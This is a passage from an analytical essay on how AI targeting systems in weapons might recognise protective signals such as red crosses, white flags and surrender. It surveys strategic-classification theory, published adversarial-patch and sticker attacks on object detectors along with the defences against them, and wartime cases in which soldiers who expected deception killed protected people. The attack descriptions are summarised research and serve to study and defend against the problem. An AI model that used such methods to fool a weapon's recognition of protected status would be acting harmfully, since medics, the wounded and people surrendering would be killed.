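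The assumption that looking more genuine takes more effort fits protective signals badly. A stolen ambulance looks genuine immediately, while a real one with a burnt-out transponder may look worse than a clumsy fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses a signal with a maximum value that all genuine people show and that anyone else can copy with less effort than acceptance is worth. Fakers can then reach any threshold that genuine people can reach, and a higher threshold excludes everybody. A painted red cross is close to this case, because a real hospital cannot display a more convincing cross than a fake one can. If the emblem is the only evidence, being stricter does not help the army exclude fakes until it stops honouring the emblem altogether, which is a worse trade-off than the one in the paper's theorem.

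In the theorem, a medic and a fighter who look equally genuine face the same burden in looking more genuine. That changes for the better if real medics have a code that they can send without any burden and that nobody else can copy. The army can then demand more proof without burdening any medic who has the code.

The theorem keeps the institution's evidence fixed as well, and this is its most serious limitation as a guide to combat AI. It covers an army that raises its threshold, but not one that goes and looks. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the institution check claims as well as score them. In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and a faker who is caught ends up 2 worse off than if he had got the loan. He could earn a real credential for 0.6 or lie about his assets for 0.2. If the lender detects 5 per cent of such lies, the expected price of lying is 0.3, and he lies. At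 40 per cent it is 1.0, and he earns the credential. In general, checking deters a faker when

probability of detection × loss when caught ≥ what he saves by faking.

A fighter has no honest way to earn a red cross for his weapons carrier, so he gains the full value of a successful fake. But the formula improves on the earlier deterrence condition, which assumed that the enemy loses the same amount on every attempt, whether or not it works. Suppose again that the enemy gains 10 from a successful fake and loses 1 on every attempt. If a failed fake also loses the enemy a vehicle and trained crew worth 20, detecting 30 per cent of fakes is enough to deter it. With the weaker evidence, a threshold of about −0.5 would achieve this with 6 wrongful rejections instead of 236. An army can therefore be fairly trusting of claims to protected status when faking them would put valuable people and equipment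 at risk. Fakes that use cheap unmanned vehicles are harder to deter, because the enemy loses little when they fail.

Increasing the penalty for failed deception has its own danger. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that does not suffer when it accuses honest people will prefer severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who cares about everyone will prefer more checking and milder penalties. On a battlefield, the usual penalty for a suspected fake is an attack, so a real ambulance mistaken for a fake is attacked too. Prosecuting fakers after proving the deception avoids this problem, but it deters only those who expect to face a court.

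Checks are sometimes wrong too. In the same model, the best amount of checking is the least that deters fakers, because any more only catches honest people. With enough checking, honest people stop applying. Medics who expect to fail a check may also stop driving out to the wounded, and an army that counted only its wrongful rejections would see fewer of them and mistake the drop for an improvement. When fakers differ in how much they lose if caught, the best policy may tolerate some faking, because deterring those with the least to lose would take more checking than it is worth. In that case, a few successful fakes would not prove that an army's refusal criteria were too lax.

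An army might also try to keep its criteria secret. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study institutions that publish several possible rules and privately commit to one. People then change their features only if the change would satisfy every published rule. In a test on artificial data, accuracy rose from 88.4 per cent with one published rule to 99.2 per cent with three, and honest people bore a smaller burden. This is an exception to the trade-off in the theorem, but only when the institution designs the real rule and the decoys together. If the real rule stays the same, adding decoys never reduces the burden and may increase it.

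Secrecy would probably work less well in war than in the model. The people in the model act only when success is certain, but an enemy with cheap fakes can gamble. He can also try a few fakes to see which work, and Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions. Real medics need to know what will make a weapon spare them, and they cannot safely test this.

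How strict the army should be depends on how clever it thinks the enemy is. The basic theory assumes that everyone knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) shows that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, this one leads to the strictest threshold and the highest social burden. The paper cites a field experiment in Kenya that paid people if an app guessed that they had high incomes. Even participants who saw exactly how the app made its guess responded erratically, though they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction.

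An army that plans for an enemy who fakes protected status perfectly may therefore reject genuine medics to stop fakes that nobody would have attempted. Planning for a clumsy enemy is also risky because the enemy may improve, particularly if it uses software to search for weaknesses. Milli and colleagues suggest that an institution could start with a lenient threshold and raise it gradually as people learn to exploit it. An army that did this would learn when to raise its threshold partly from cases where the enemy had exploited its refusals to attack, so some of its soldiers would die in the meantime for the sake of the medics' safety.

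## Hardening the recognition model itself

An army can raise its threshold without changing its recognition model. Developers can also retrain the model so that tricks change its output less often. Retraining need not demand more proof from genuine medics, but the best-established method usually makes a model somewhat worse at recognising ordinary images, and the loss is larger for some kinds of image than for others.

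### Two ways to fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The alteration may mean nothing to a person. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, describe slightly altered images that led models to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The sentry guns in Kwik's fictional town made a similar mistake.

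An alteration can make a model report something that is absent or miss something that is present. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these appearing attacks and hiding attacks. In an appearing attack, a pattern on an ammunition lorry might register as a red cross, so the weapon would hold fire and the soldiers facing the lorry would bear the risk. In a hiding attack, the model might miss the cross on a real hospital. A weapon that should have aborted would then attack, and patients would die even though nobody had judged the cross to be false. An enemy who benefits when the other side kills civilians has a motive to arrange this, and the hospital's staff might notice nothing wrong with their sign.

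The effect of hiding a person depends on what the weapon does. A weapon that searches for people to attack will pass over a man it cannot detect, but one that aborts when civilians are near the target will not abort for him.

Hardening the model does not help when someone misuses a protective emblem, such as by painting an ordinary red cross on an ammunition lorry or using a stolen ICRC badge, because the model identifies the emblem correctly. It could help against Kwik's patterned sunglasses.

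Amoroso and his co-authors want humans to act as a fail-safe, since no operator who saw the picture would mistake a bus for an ostrich. An operator who sees only the system's label could request an explanation for it, but the explanation may be unreliable. In one experiment they describe, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the system still classified it correctly, but the explanation attributed the classification to the cloudy sky.

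### From stop signs to aerial cameras

Early research on altered physical objects used stop signs, and two groups disagreed about how much danger these signs posed to drivers. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Jiajun Lu and his co-authors photographed printed, altered stop signs from various distances and found that most of the alterations stopped working, especially from further away. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt and his co-authors reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the target model misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car.

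In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors on the other team's pictures and videos (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu's group argued that the stickers had fooled only a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign in a whole scene, and the box it draws around the sign shifts from frame to frame, which probably disrupts the stickers' pattern.

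Lu's group was right about those signs, but less than a year later *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) presented new alterations designed to fool detectors. Outdoors, one detector missed the sign in 72.5 per cent of frames with an altered poster and 63.5 per cent with stickers. The poster also fooled a second detector, which it was not designed for, in 40.2 per cent of outdoor frames. A developer who says that nobody has yet fooled his model's recognition of red crosses is in roughly the position Lu's group was in before that paper.

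Commercial products have proved harder to fool than laboratory models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Their overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. However, at least one attack worked every time against a particular function.

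One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed at every look, but to fake one he has to succeed only once. Suppose that the looks are independent. A trick that hides a sign in 80 per cent of looks has only an 11 per cent chance of hiding it in all of ten looks. A trick that makes a false sign appear in 20 per cent of looks has an 89 per cent chance of working at least once in ten.

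In a weapon, this kind of memory would protect real hospitals but also help fakers. Suppose that, because of smoke, a weapon detects a hospital's real red cross in only half its camera images. With the same recognition model, a weapon that aborts after a single detection would almost certainly spare the hospital, while one that aborts only if it detects the cross in every image would almost certainly strike it.

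Aerial cameras are closer to what many weapons use, and printed patterns still work against them. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the arrangement that worked best in simulation was not the one that worked best when they printed it and filmed it from above. A supplier that tests its model only on simulated attacks may therefore prepare it for the wrong attacks.

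### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training. Developers take a labelled image, such as a photograph of a van, and search for the small change that pushes the model furthest from the right answer. They then adjust the model so that it answers "van" for the changed image too. They repeat this throughout training, because the most damaging change differs as the model improves. In symbols, they choose the model's parameters θ to

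minimise the average, over all images x with labels y, of the largest loss L(f(x + δ), y) that any change δ of size ε or less can cause.

Here f is the model, the loss L measures how wrong its answer is, and ε limits the size of the change.

The method can make a model less accurate on ordinary images, because it teaches the model to rely less on some details that are helpful but easy to manipulate. The size of the loss varies. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on unaltered images fell by up to 20 per cent, and one hardened detector that lost 36 per cent on a similar measure. But in *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), hardening a detector of people lowered its score on one set of ordinary pictures only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4 out of 100, and raised it on another set from 86.4 to 92.5. The detector's score also rose from 37.3 to 77.6 against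 one kind of printed patch, and from 0.2 to 60.2 against clothing designed to hide the wearer. *PBCAT* leaves open whether some loss on ordinary images is unavoidable.

Developers can instead add a filter that looks for suspicious patches and removes them before the image reaches the model. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, most of this general kind, on 94,000 images. The best raised the average score for detecting people in attacked images from about 31 to 77, but attackers who designed their patches around a defence could often get past it. The defence that was best at locating patches was not the best at restoring detection of the person. For a protective signal, measuring how well a defence finds patches is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether the system recognises the medic.

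Military developers may also have few suitable pictures. *ARMOR* studies aerial car detectors trained on fewer than 1,000 images. During part of the training, its method blacks out everything except the cars and puts random patches on them, so that the model learns to depend less on the background. The resulting detectors kept a confidence above 0.90 on ordinary images and resisted printed patches better than earlier defences did. For protective signals, though, the background can be evidence. A row of stretchers beside a tent helps show that the cross on the tent is genuine, and a model trained to depend less on the background may give the stretchers less weight.

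### Which images pay for robustness

An average loss of a few points can hide a much larger loss for one class of image. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs divided equally into ten classes. They trained one model normally and another of the same design adversarially, then counted the errors in each class. The table shows the two classes with the most errors under normal training and the two with the fewest.

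| Class | Ordinary images, normal training | Ordinary images, adversarial training | Attacked images, normal training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 100% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 100% | 34.3% |

Hardening reduced accuracy on ordinary images most for cats, the class that also gained the least protection against attack. Errors roughly tripled for both cats and cars, but in 1,000 ordinary pictures of each, hardening added 235 mistakes about cats and 43 about cars. If the pictures were of people relying on a protective signal, the number of additional mistakes would matter more than the proportional increase.

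Xu and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a simple model with two classes, one more varied than the other. Suppose, in an invented example, that a classifier uses a single measurement to tell military lorries from civilian vehicles carrying the wounded. The lorries average −2 and, because they look alike, have a standard deviation of only 1. The civilian vehicles, which include vans, taxis and tractors, average 2 with a standard deviation of 2. If the two groups are equally common, the most accurate dividing line is at about −0.34, which misclassifies 12 per cent of the civilian vehicles and 5 per cent of the lorries.

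Now the developers train against tricks that can shift any measurement by 1 point. In the worst case, these tricks bring the two groups closer together, and the best dividing line moves to about 0.24. When nobody has tampered with the vehicles, the hardened model misclassifies 19 per cent of the civilian ones and 1 per cent of the lorries. The training has had the same effect as raising the threshold, although the developers never decided to demand more proof of civilian status.

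*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same unevenness across several image collections and model designs. Normally trained models already recognized some classes less well than others, and adversarial training tended to widen the gaps. Different models struggled with much the same classes, which suggests that the cause lies mainly in the images. For example, models do badly on cats and dogs partly because the two look alike.

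*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 22 hardened models. The cat class had the least guaranteed resistance to attack in 13 of the 17 models trained on CIFAR-10. The gap between the strongest and weakest classes tended to be larger in models that were more robust overall, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. But in their detailed results, the more robust models generally protected even their weakest class better, and their classes were usually more equal on a measure that accounts for overall robustness.

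Developers can try to reduce the gap. Xu and colleagues propose training in which no class's error may exceed the average by more than a set margin. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists several later methods, including some that give weak classes more weight and one that focuses training on the worst-performing class. It also cites work that found a trade-off between robustness and fairness, so an army that insisted on equal treatment of medics might have to accept that a few more tricks would succeed.

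Other ways of improving robustness could further reduce accuracy on unusual cases. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10,000 most difficult pictures from the 50,000 used for adversarial training. Accuracy under attack rose from 51.8 to 53.4 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87.2 to 84.7 per cent. In a related test, a model hardened without the 5,000 most difficult pictures got almost none of them right under attack. Lee and colleagues propose keeping the difficult pictures and training the model to be less certain about them, rather than simply removing them. Still, a developer whose contract rewards resistance to deception has a reason to delete difficult pictures, such as those of blurred crosses or half-hidden casualties.

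### Wounded people and improvised flags

None of these experiments included a red cross, a white flag or a person surrendering, so any conclusion about protective signals is inferred from results on animals, vehicles and pedestrians. The inference is fairly strong for some signals. A regulation red cross on a white background has a fixed shape and strong colours, so it is probably one of the easier classes. An improvised white flag may be a shirt on a stick or a pillowcase at a window, and it can look like washing. A wounded man lying in a ditch looks much like a rifleman taking cover there. Improvised flags and wounded people both vary widely in appearance and resemble something unprotected, as the hard classes did.

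They are also likely to be rare in training data. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a simple kind of model and bell-curve data, robustness widens the accuracy gap between a common class and a rare one. In one example, where the common class is about seven times as frequent as the rare one, a normal model misclassifies fewer than 0.1 per cent of either class. The robust model does equally well on the common class but misclassifies half of the rare one. The researchers chose numbers that make the effect large, and they found that rarity has a different effect when extreme values are more frequent than in a bell curve.

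The small loss in *PBCAT*, from 96.2 to 95.4, is a reason for optimism, but the score covers all the people in the test pictures together. If it were a simple average and 2 per cent of those people were lying on the ground, a loss of 40 points for them alone would account for the whole fall. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published score alone is not enough to rule it out.

### Liveness checks in face recognition

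Face recognition has a similar problem with fakes. When someone unlocks a bank account with his face, a liveness check tries to confirm that the face is real and not a thief's photograph or mask. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines one error rate for fakes that the check accepts and another for genuine users it rejects. The first corresponds to exploited refusals and the second to wrongful rejections.

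As with refusal criteria, neither rate means much without the other, because a check can avoid accepting fakes by rejecting everyone. Both rates also have to be measured at the same threshold. Otherwise, a supplier could quote the fakes accepted at its strictest threshold and the customers rejected at its most lenient. The standard also requires a separate figure for each type of fake, so that good results against paper photographs don't hide bad results against masks. A military buyer needs the same breakdown for genuine signals, because wounded people may be wrongly rejected much more often than marked ambulances.

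A bank can tolerate more wrongful rejections than an army can, because its customers can try again. If a check rejects 10 per cent of genuine attempts and the attempts are independent, only one customer in 1,000 is rejected three times in a row. Repeated attempts also help thieves, since a fake that works 5 per cent of the time has a 14 per cent chance of working at least once in three attempts. A medic whom a weapon fails to recognise may not get a second attempt, so an army should judge the weapon by its error rate on the first attempt unless the weapon actually checks again before firing.

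### Tests for a military buyer

A buyer should ask what share of genuine signals of each type the system rejects before and after hardening. The types should include at least marked vehicles and buildings, raised hands, white flags, wounded people and civilians without any sign. The test pictures should include the smoke, damage and awkward angles that real medics cannot avoid. The buyer should also limit the rejection rate for the worst type, because a good average could come almost entirely from clean red crosses.

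The results should show what the system mistook each signal for. Confusing a red crescent with a red cross harms nobody, but classifying a wounded man as a rifleman may kill him. An accuracy figure that counts both errors equally will mislead a buyer about the danger.

The supplier should report how many fakes the system accepts at the same settings, counting simple deceptions such as a painted cross separately from patterns designed to fool the model. The testers who design those patterns should know how the defence works and try printed versions outdoors. They also need to test the complete weapon, since its memory and its rules for aborting can change the outcome even if the model stays the same.

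Such tests need many examples of rare signals. If a system recognises all of 300 independent genuine surrenders, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that it rejects no more than about 1 per cent of surrenders like those in the test. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, the system would have to recognise about 3,000 without a mistake. Most of the pictures would probably have to be staged, and actors who know that nobody will shoot them may raise their hands more neatly than frightened soldiers do. The buyer has to repeat the tests each time the supplier retrains the model, because the new version may recognise some signals less well than the old one did.

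## What happened when soldiers expected deception

Soldiers in several recent wars expected to be tricked, and what they did is the closest evidence for how a suspicious machine might treat genuine signals. Staged pictures of actors with raised hands cannot show how people behave when they expect a trick. Most of the evidence from these wars comes from journalists, human rights organisations and inquiries by the armies that did the shooting, and hardly any of it is statistical.

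### Three hostages in Shejaiya

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three Israeli hostages, Yotam Haim, Samar Talalka and Alon Shamriz, who had escaped from Hamas and were walking towards them. The three men were shirtless, and one was waving a makeshift white flag. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its investigators' conclusions on 28 December in *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023).

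The hostages had probably been asking for help for five days. On 10 December, soldiers found a note with the word "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, alongside a Hamas member's identity card. The army examined the note but found nothing linking it to hostages in the area, and the troops thought it was bait.

On the same day, a reconnaissance unit sent a dog into a building to look for explosives, and gunmen inside opened fire. During the battle, the unit's commanders heard voices calling "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. The commanders thought Hamas was trying to draw them inside, as it had done to troops before, and engineers suspected the building contained explosives. The soldiers withdrew and directed tank and helicopter fire at the building. Investigators later recovered a camera from the dead dog and heard the hostages on the recording. They concluded that the captors had died in the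 battle and that the hostages had then probably fled.

On 14 December, drone footage showed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men later died. The troops suspected another trap because there were blue barrels nearby, of a kind they had often found in booby-trapped places.

The next morning, a soldier stationed in a building saw three men several dozen metres away. According to the senior officer cited in *Initial IDF probe* (Fabian, 2023), the soldier believed that Hamas was using them as a lure. He fired immediately, killing two of the men, and shouted "terrorists!" to the other troops. The third man fled into a building. About 15 minutes later, the battalion commander heard him shouting for help in Hebrew, ordered the troops to hold fire and called him over. Two soldiers did not hear the order over the noise of a tank and killed him as he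 came out.

| Signal | Why the troops doubted it | Other causes of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Note | A Hamas member's identity card lay beside it | The army had no intelligence about hostages in that spot |
| Cries from the building | Gunmen were firing from inside, and Hamas had used lures before | Suspected explosives made it dangerous to go in and look |
| Signs on a wall | Blue barrels suggested a booby trap | Units and the hostage command shared information poorly |
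| White flag | The soldier took the men for a lure | He had a limited view, and he broke procedure by firing |
| Third man's shouts | The commander believed them | Two soldiers did not hear the order to hold fire |

Suspicion explains most of what happened to the first three signals. The white flag is less clear, because the army's final account emphasises that the soldier had a limited view of the man waving it. If the soldier never saw the flag, he could not have judged it fake, though he may still have thought that three men walking towards him were bait. The third man died mainly because of the noise, although the soldiers who shot him had probably also heard someone call him a terrorist.

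Each doubt had a reason specific to its circumstances, and a soldier who knew of only one signal could reasonably have been wary of it. The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, wanted units to report possible signs of hostages to the command responsible for finding them, and wanted that command to pass more information back. If all the reports had been in one place, somebody might have noticed that the messages from those four days were consistent with one another.

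But better communication might not have been enough. If a soldier expects a lure and thinks Hamas would shout "help" as readily as a hostage would, hearing the word gives him no reason to change his mind, however often it is repeated. Only a signal that would be hard to include in a trap can reassure him. The men's bare chests were nearly such a signal. The army had met several apparently unarmed civilians in Shejaiya who turned out to be suicide bombers, and a shirtless man has nowhere to hide an explosive vest, but he could still be leading soldiers towards hidden gunmen.

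The soldiers also had a mistaken idea of who was in the area. The officer told Fabian that the army had not identified any Palestinian civilians there in recent days. He said the only people it had seen in civilian clothes were Hamas fighters, often unarmed, who collected weapons from one building, fired them and ran to another. A soldier who thinks almost nobody in civilian clothes is a civilian will need very strong evidence to believe that someone is. The army discovered its mistake because the dead men were hostages it had been looking for. If they had been Palestinian civilians, it might never have investigated or revised its estimate.

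According to the officer, the soldiers had fired against protocol both times. Suspicion therefore led them to break rules that no one had changed. Halevi said the men were not moving threateningly and that it would have been right to confirm who they were before firing. Under new instructions, troops were to watch for spoken Hebrew, raised hands and clothing. Speaking Hebrew would help an escaped hostage more than most Palestinian civilians.

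### False surrenders and civilian clothes in Iraq

The sequence is clearer in the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, where known fakes came first and harsher treatment followed. Within days, Iraqi soldiers pretending to surrender had killed several US Marines in at least two ambushes, according to *Perfidy in Iraq* (2003), a Heritage Foundation commentary by the retired US Army major Dana Dillon. In *Iraq Flouting Laws of War, Geneva Conventions*, a Pentagon news service article of 24 March, Garamone (2003) expected troops to become "loath to accept surrenders" from such an enemy.

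Two days later, Dillon wrote that US soldiers had become far more likely to shoot Iraqis who did something wrong while surrendering. He did not expect them to start shooting people who surrendered properly. DCAF's study of surrender repeats his account but cites only Dillon for it, so it is not independent confirmation. Dillon gave no figures, and it's hard to tell how much he learned from soldiers and how much he inferred.

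Synovitz (2003), a reporter travelling with the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division, provided better evidence. The division's soldiers could not fire at anyone in civilian clothes without confirming that he had a weapon. Near Nasiriyah, two Iraqi soldiers dressed as civilians charged a patrol on a motorcycle. The US gunner hesitated until a voice on the radio warned him that the passenger had a grenade launcher. At Samawah, about 20 commandos in civilian robes met a US column in a dust storm and waved as if pleased to see it. The soldiers again hesitated until they saw the outlines of launchers.

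Iraqi scouts also sat in the open and phoned the positions of US troops to mortar teams. After one such call, six mortar rounds landed near a US column and critically injured a sergeant. On 25 March, the army changed its rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may fire. Soldiers could now treat any Iraqi in civilian clothes who watched US troops while carrying a mobile phone as a legitimate target. A lookout who directs mortar fire loses his protection, but a civilian phoning his brother about the tanks outside would have looked much the same to soldiers.

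By 28 March, battalion commander John Charlton was saying his soldiers' reluctance to fire at Iraqis in civilian clothes was fading fast as they got used to Iraqi tactics. The soldiers still let women and children flee the fighting, but increasingly suspected young men in civilian vehicles. Synovitz heard the same from infantrymen. This is fairly strong evidence that Iraqi deception changed how soldiers behaved, because Charlton was describing his own men and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. However, he also said they were becoming battle-hardened, which might have made them quicker to shoot whatever the enemy wore. Neither he nor Synovitz counted the civilians who died as a result.

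### The Najaf car bomb and the checkpoints

The next day, 29 March, a taxi driver blew himself up at a roadblock near Najaf and killed four soldiers from the same division. RFE/RL (2003) reported that they had been approaching the taxi to inspect it, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the driver had beckoned them over. The bomber exploited the closer look that careful soldiers take when they are unsure. After such an attack, soldiers know that inspecting a taxi could kill them, even though they may be no more certain that the next one is dangerous.

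On 31 March, soldiers from the division fired on a van full of civilians. US Central Command said they had killed seven women and children after the driver ignored hand signals, warning shots and shots into the engine. According to PBS NewsHour's *Iraqi Civillian Casualties Result From Incidents At Checkpoints* (2003), a *Washington Post* reporter at the scene put the number of dead at ten and heard a captain rebuke the soldiers for not firing warning shots quickly enough. If he was right, the warnings may have given the family very little time to stop.

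Several facts connect this shooting to the bomb. It came two days later and involved the same division, at a time when checkpoint troops were on heightened alert. AFP reported, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that US forces were now approaching Iraqi civilians with much greater caution. On 1 April, Marines elsewhere in southern Iraq killed an unarmed driver at a checkpoint and badly wounded his passenger. One Marine at the scene said he had feared that the man was a suicide bomber, the most direct statement of motive in any of these shootings.

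Two US generals denied that the rules of engagement at checkpoints had changed. They may have been right, since the same rule can produce more shootings if soldiers decide sooner that a car is a threat. One of the generals, Vincent Brooks, said that troops were trying to keep possible attackers at a distance. The unit in the van shooting had another reason to be nervous. According to a reconstruction on the legal website FindLaw, it was screening traffic for Iraqi fighters, who had already used the roads to get behind US lines and attack supply units.

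Poor procedure also killed people at checkpoints, whether or not soldiers were suspicious. In a Baghdad case from later in 2003, which Human Rights Watch investigated, two cars drove towards a checkpoint during a power cut, apparently without knowing it was there. The first came fast with music blaring and did not stop, and soldiers killed the driver. They then fired without warning on the second car before it reached the checkpoint, killing a father and three children. Nobody in either car had faked anything, although the soldiers may have thought the cars were attacking together. Human Rights Watch (2005) reported that a US military investigation into another checkpoint shooting found that the unit had never been trained in the proper procedures and relied on informal ones passed from unit to unit.

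Knowing that the enemy cheats does not always make soldiers fire more readily. In Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Ground War*, a US colonel describes an Iraqi fighter who came out of a house in Najaf using two women and a child as shields. The colonel's troops held their fire until the women broke free, and killed the man only after he had started shooting. When Iraqi forces lined up civilians in front of their vehicles at a bridge, the Americans stopped firing. These soldiers knew that the enemy was exploiting their restraint, but they could see that the people being used as shields were real civilians. When fighters wore civilian clothes, however, soldiers could not tell which people were civilians.

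### Sri Lankan soldiers who stopped taking prisoners

Dillon's commentary also describes an interview with the chief of the Sri Lankan army in February 2001, during the civil war with the Tamil Tigers. The army was reporting large numbers of dead Tigers but very few prisoners, and Dillon asked why. A subordinate began to talk about training problems and the "suicidal" nature of the Tigers, but the general stopped him. He said the Tigers often used surrender as a ruse and mixed gunmen and suicide bombers into surrendering groups. Most of his soldiers therefore would not risk their lives to take a prisoner and instead shot Tigers on sight.

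If this is accurate, surrender had almost stopped protecting people. The claim rests on one conversation, which Dillon published two years later. The general had a motive to blame the Tigers, since an army that refuses to let its enemies surrender is breaking the law. But he rejected his subordinate's explanation, which was less damaging to the army. Dillon does not give the number of false surrenders or say whether the army had taken more prisoners before they began, so his account does not show how many it took to weaken the protection.

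Once soldiers shoot on sight, the evidence for doing so can get stronger even if the number of fake surrenders doesn't rise. Suppose 100 Tigers sincerely want to surrender and five want to fake it. At first, fakes make up about 5 per cent of surrenders. When word spreads that soldiers shoot people who surrender, 90 of the sincere Tigers fight on or run away instead. The five fakers may be harder to deter, particularly if they are suicide bombers. If all five still try, they now account for a third of surrenders, and soldiers who notice this will feel that they were right to shoot.

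Soldiers can also become suspicious because of a misunderstanding. During the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers at Goose Green raised a white flag, and Argentine fire killed a British lieutenant and two of his men who went forward to accept the surrender. DCAF describes the incident as disputed, because the soldiers who fired may have belonged to a different group that did not know about the flag. Either way, the shooting would have looked like perfidy to the British troops watching.

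### Ambulances in Afghanistan and Rafah

In January 2018, a Taliban bomber drove an ambulance full of explosives into the centre of Kabul and killed about 100 people. After an earlier attack using an ambulance in Afghanistan, Jacques de Maio, then the ICRC's head of operations for South Asia, called such deception perfidy. The ICRC's *Emblem misuse on ambulances in Afghanistan* quotes his warning that these acts "undermine the delivery of and access to health care". His warning describes a danger, so it is weaker evidence than a record of soldiers later firing on real ambulances would be.

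Such a record seems to exist for the killing of 15 medics and rescue workers in Tel al-Sultan, a district of Rafah in southern Gaza, on 23 March 2025. Eight worked for the Palestinian Red Crescent, six for the Civil Defence and one for the United Nations. The IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025), published the following month, describes Hamas's repeated use of ambulances to carry fighters and weapons as the background to the incident.

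Israeli troops waiting in ambush first fired on a vehicle they had identified as Hamas's, killing two people. About an hour later, surveillance reported that five vehicles were approaching fast. The vehicles stopped near the troops and the passengers got out quickly. The deputy battalion commander concluded that Hamas had come to help the people in the first vehicle, and ordered his men to fire. This second shooting killed twelve people, according to Business Day's *IDF inquiry into killings of Gaza medics reveals ‘professional failures’* (2025). Fifteen minutes later, the troops breached their orders by firing on a UN vehicle, killing one more person.

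The army said that the deputy commander had not recognised the ambulances because of poor night visibility. He could see only the fire engine and took it for an ordinary truck, according to The Times of Israel's *Investigation finds no evidence rescue workers were executed*. The army had at first claimed that the vehicles had no emergency lights on, but withdrew this after a video found on a dead medic's phone showed the lights flashing, CBS News reported. The army's drone footage showed soldiers 20 to 30 metres from the ambulances, according to BreakingNews.ie. Forensic Architecture's *The Massacre of Aid Workers in Tel al-Sultan* (2026) concluded that the vehicles were clearly marked and that the troops faced no threat.

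If the army's account is right, distrust of the emblem cannot directly explain the second shooting, because the deputy commander did not know that an emblem was there. The army also said that other ambulances had passed along the route that night without trouble. The first identification seems to have misled him. Once he believed that the first vehicle belonged to Hamas, he took the people rushing to help it for Hamas fighters too. Rescue workers who do their job well can resemble reinforcements, because they drive fast, stop beside the casualties and jump out.

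If Forensic Architecture is right, the soldiers could have recognised the vehicles and fired anyway. Their motive might then have been suspicion of ambulances, indifference or a wish to kill the medics. The army dismissed the deputy commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) reports that on 19 August 2026 the army announced criminal investigations into this case and the killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab and her family, its first into troops' conduct in the Gaza war. What the soldiers saw and believed remains in dispute, so Rafah is weaker evidence than Shejaiya that fear of deception gets people killed.

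### Accusations of misuse as pretexts

An army that has attacked medics has a motive to accuse the enemy of misusing ambulances. In 1935 and 1936, Italian aircraft bombed Red Cross field hospitals in Ethiopia, and Italy defended itself partly by accusing the Ethiopians of abusing the emblem. If most such accusations are pretexts, the ICRC's argument about trust is weaker. If an army would have bombed a hospital anyway, it did not do so because fakes had eroded its trust in the red cross, and stopping the fakes would do little to protect the patients.

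Some accusations are true, however. When US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld accused Iraq in March 2003 of disguising its soldiers as civilians, Iraq's information minister called it a "cheap lie" and said that ordinary Iraqis had taken up arms. But witnesses with little reason to invent excuses for the Americans supported the accusation. Residents later told Human Rights Watch that many of the fighters in civilian clothes belonged to the army or to pro-government militias. A paramedic in Najaf said that armed militiamen had climbed into an ambulance on the night of 23 March and used it as cover to reach the battle. Five days later, an intelligence official took an ambulance from the same centre, posed as its driver and scouted a road.

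In the Rafah case, the army said that Hamas used ambulances for military purposes, but it did not say that the deputy commander had seen signs of this in these ambulances. It also said that six of the dead were Hamas members, but did not name them. It identified them only after the shooting, so their membership could not have been a reason for firing. An accusation of misuse explains a shooting only if the person who fired knew about the misuse and had some reason to connect it with the vehicle in front of him.

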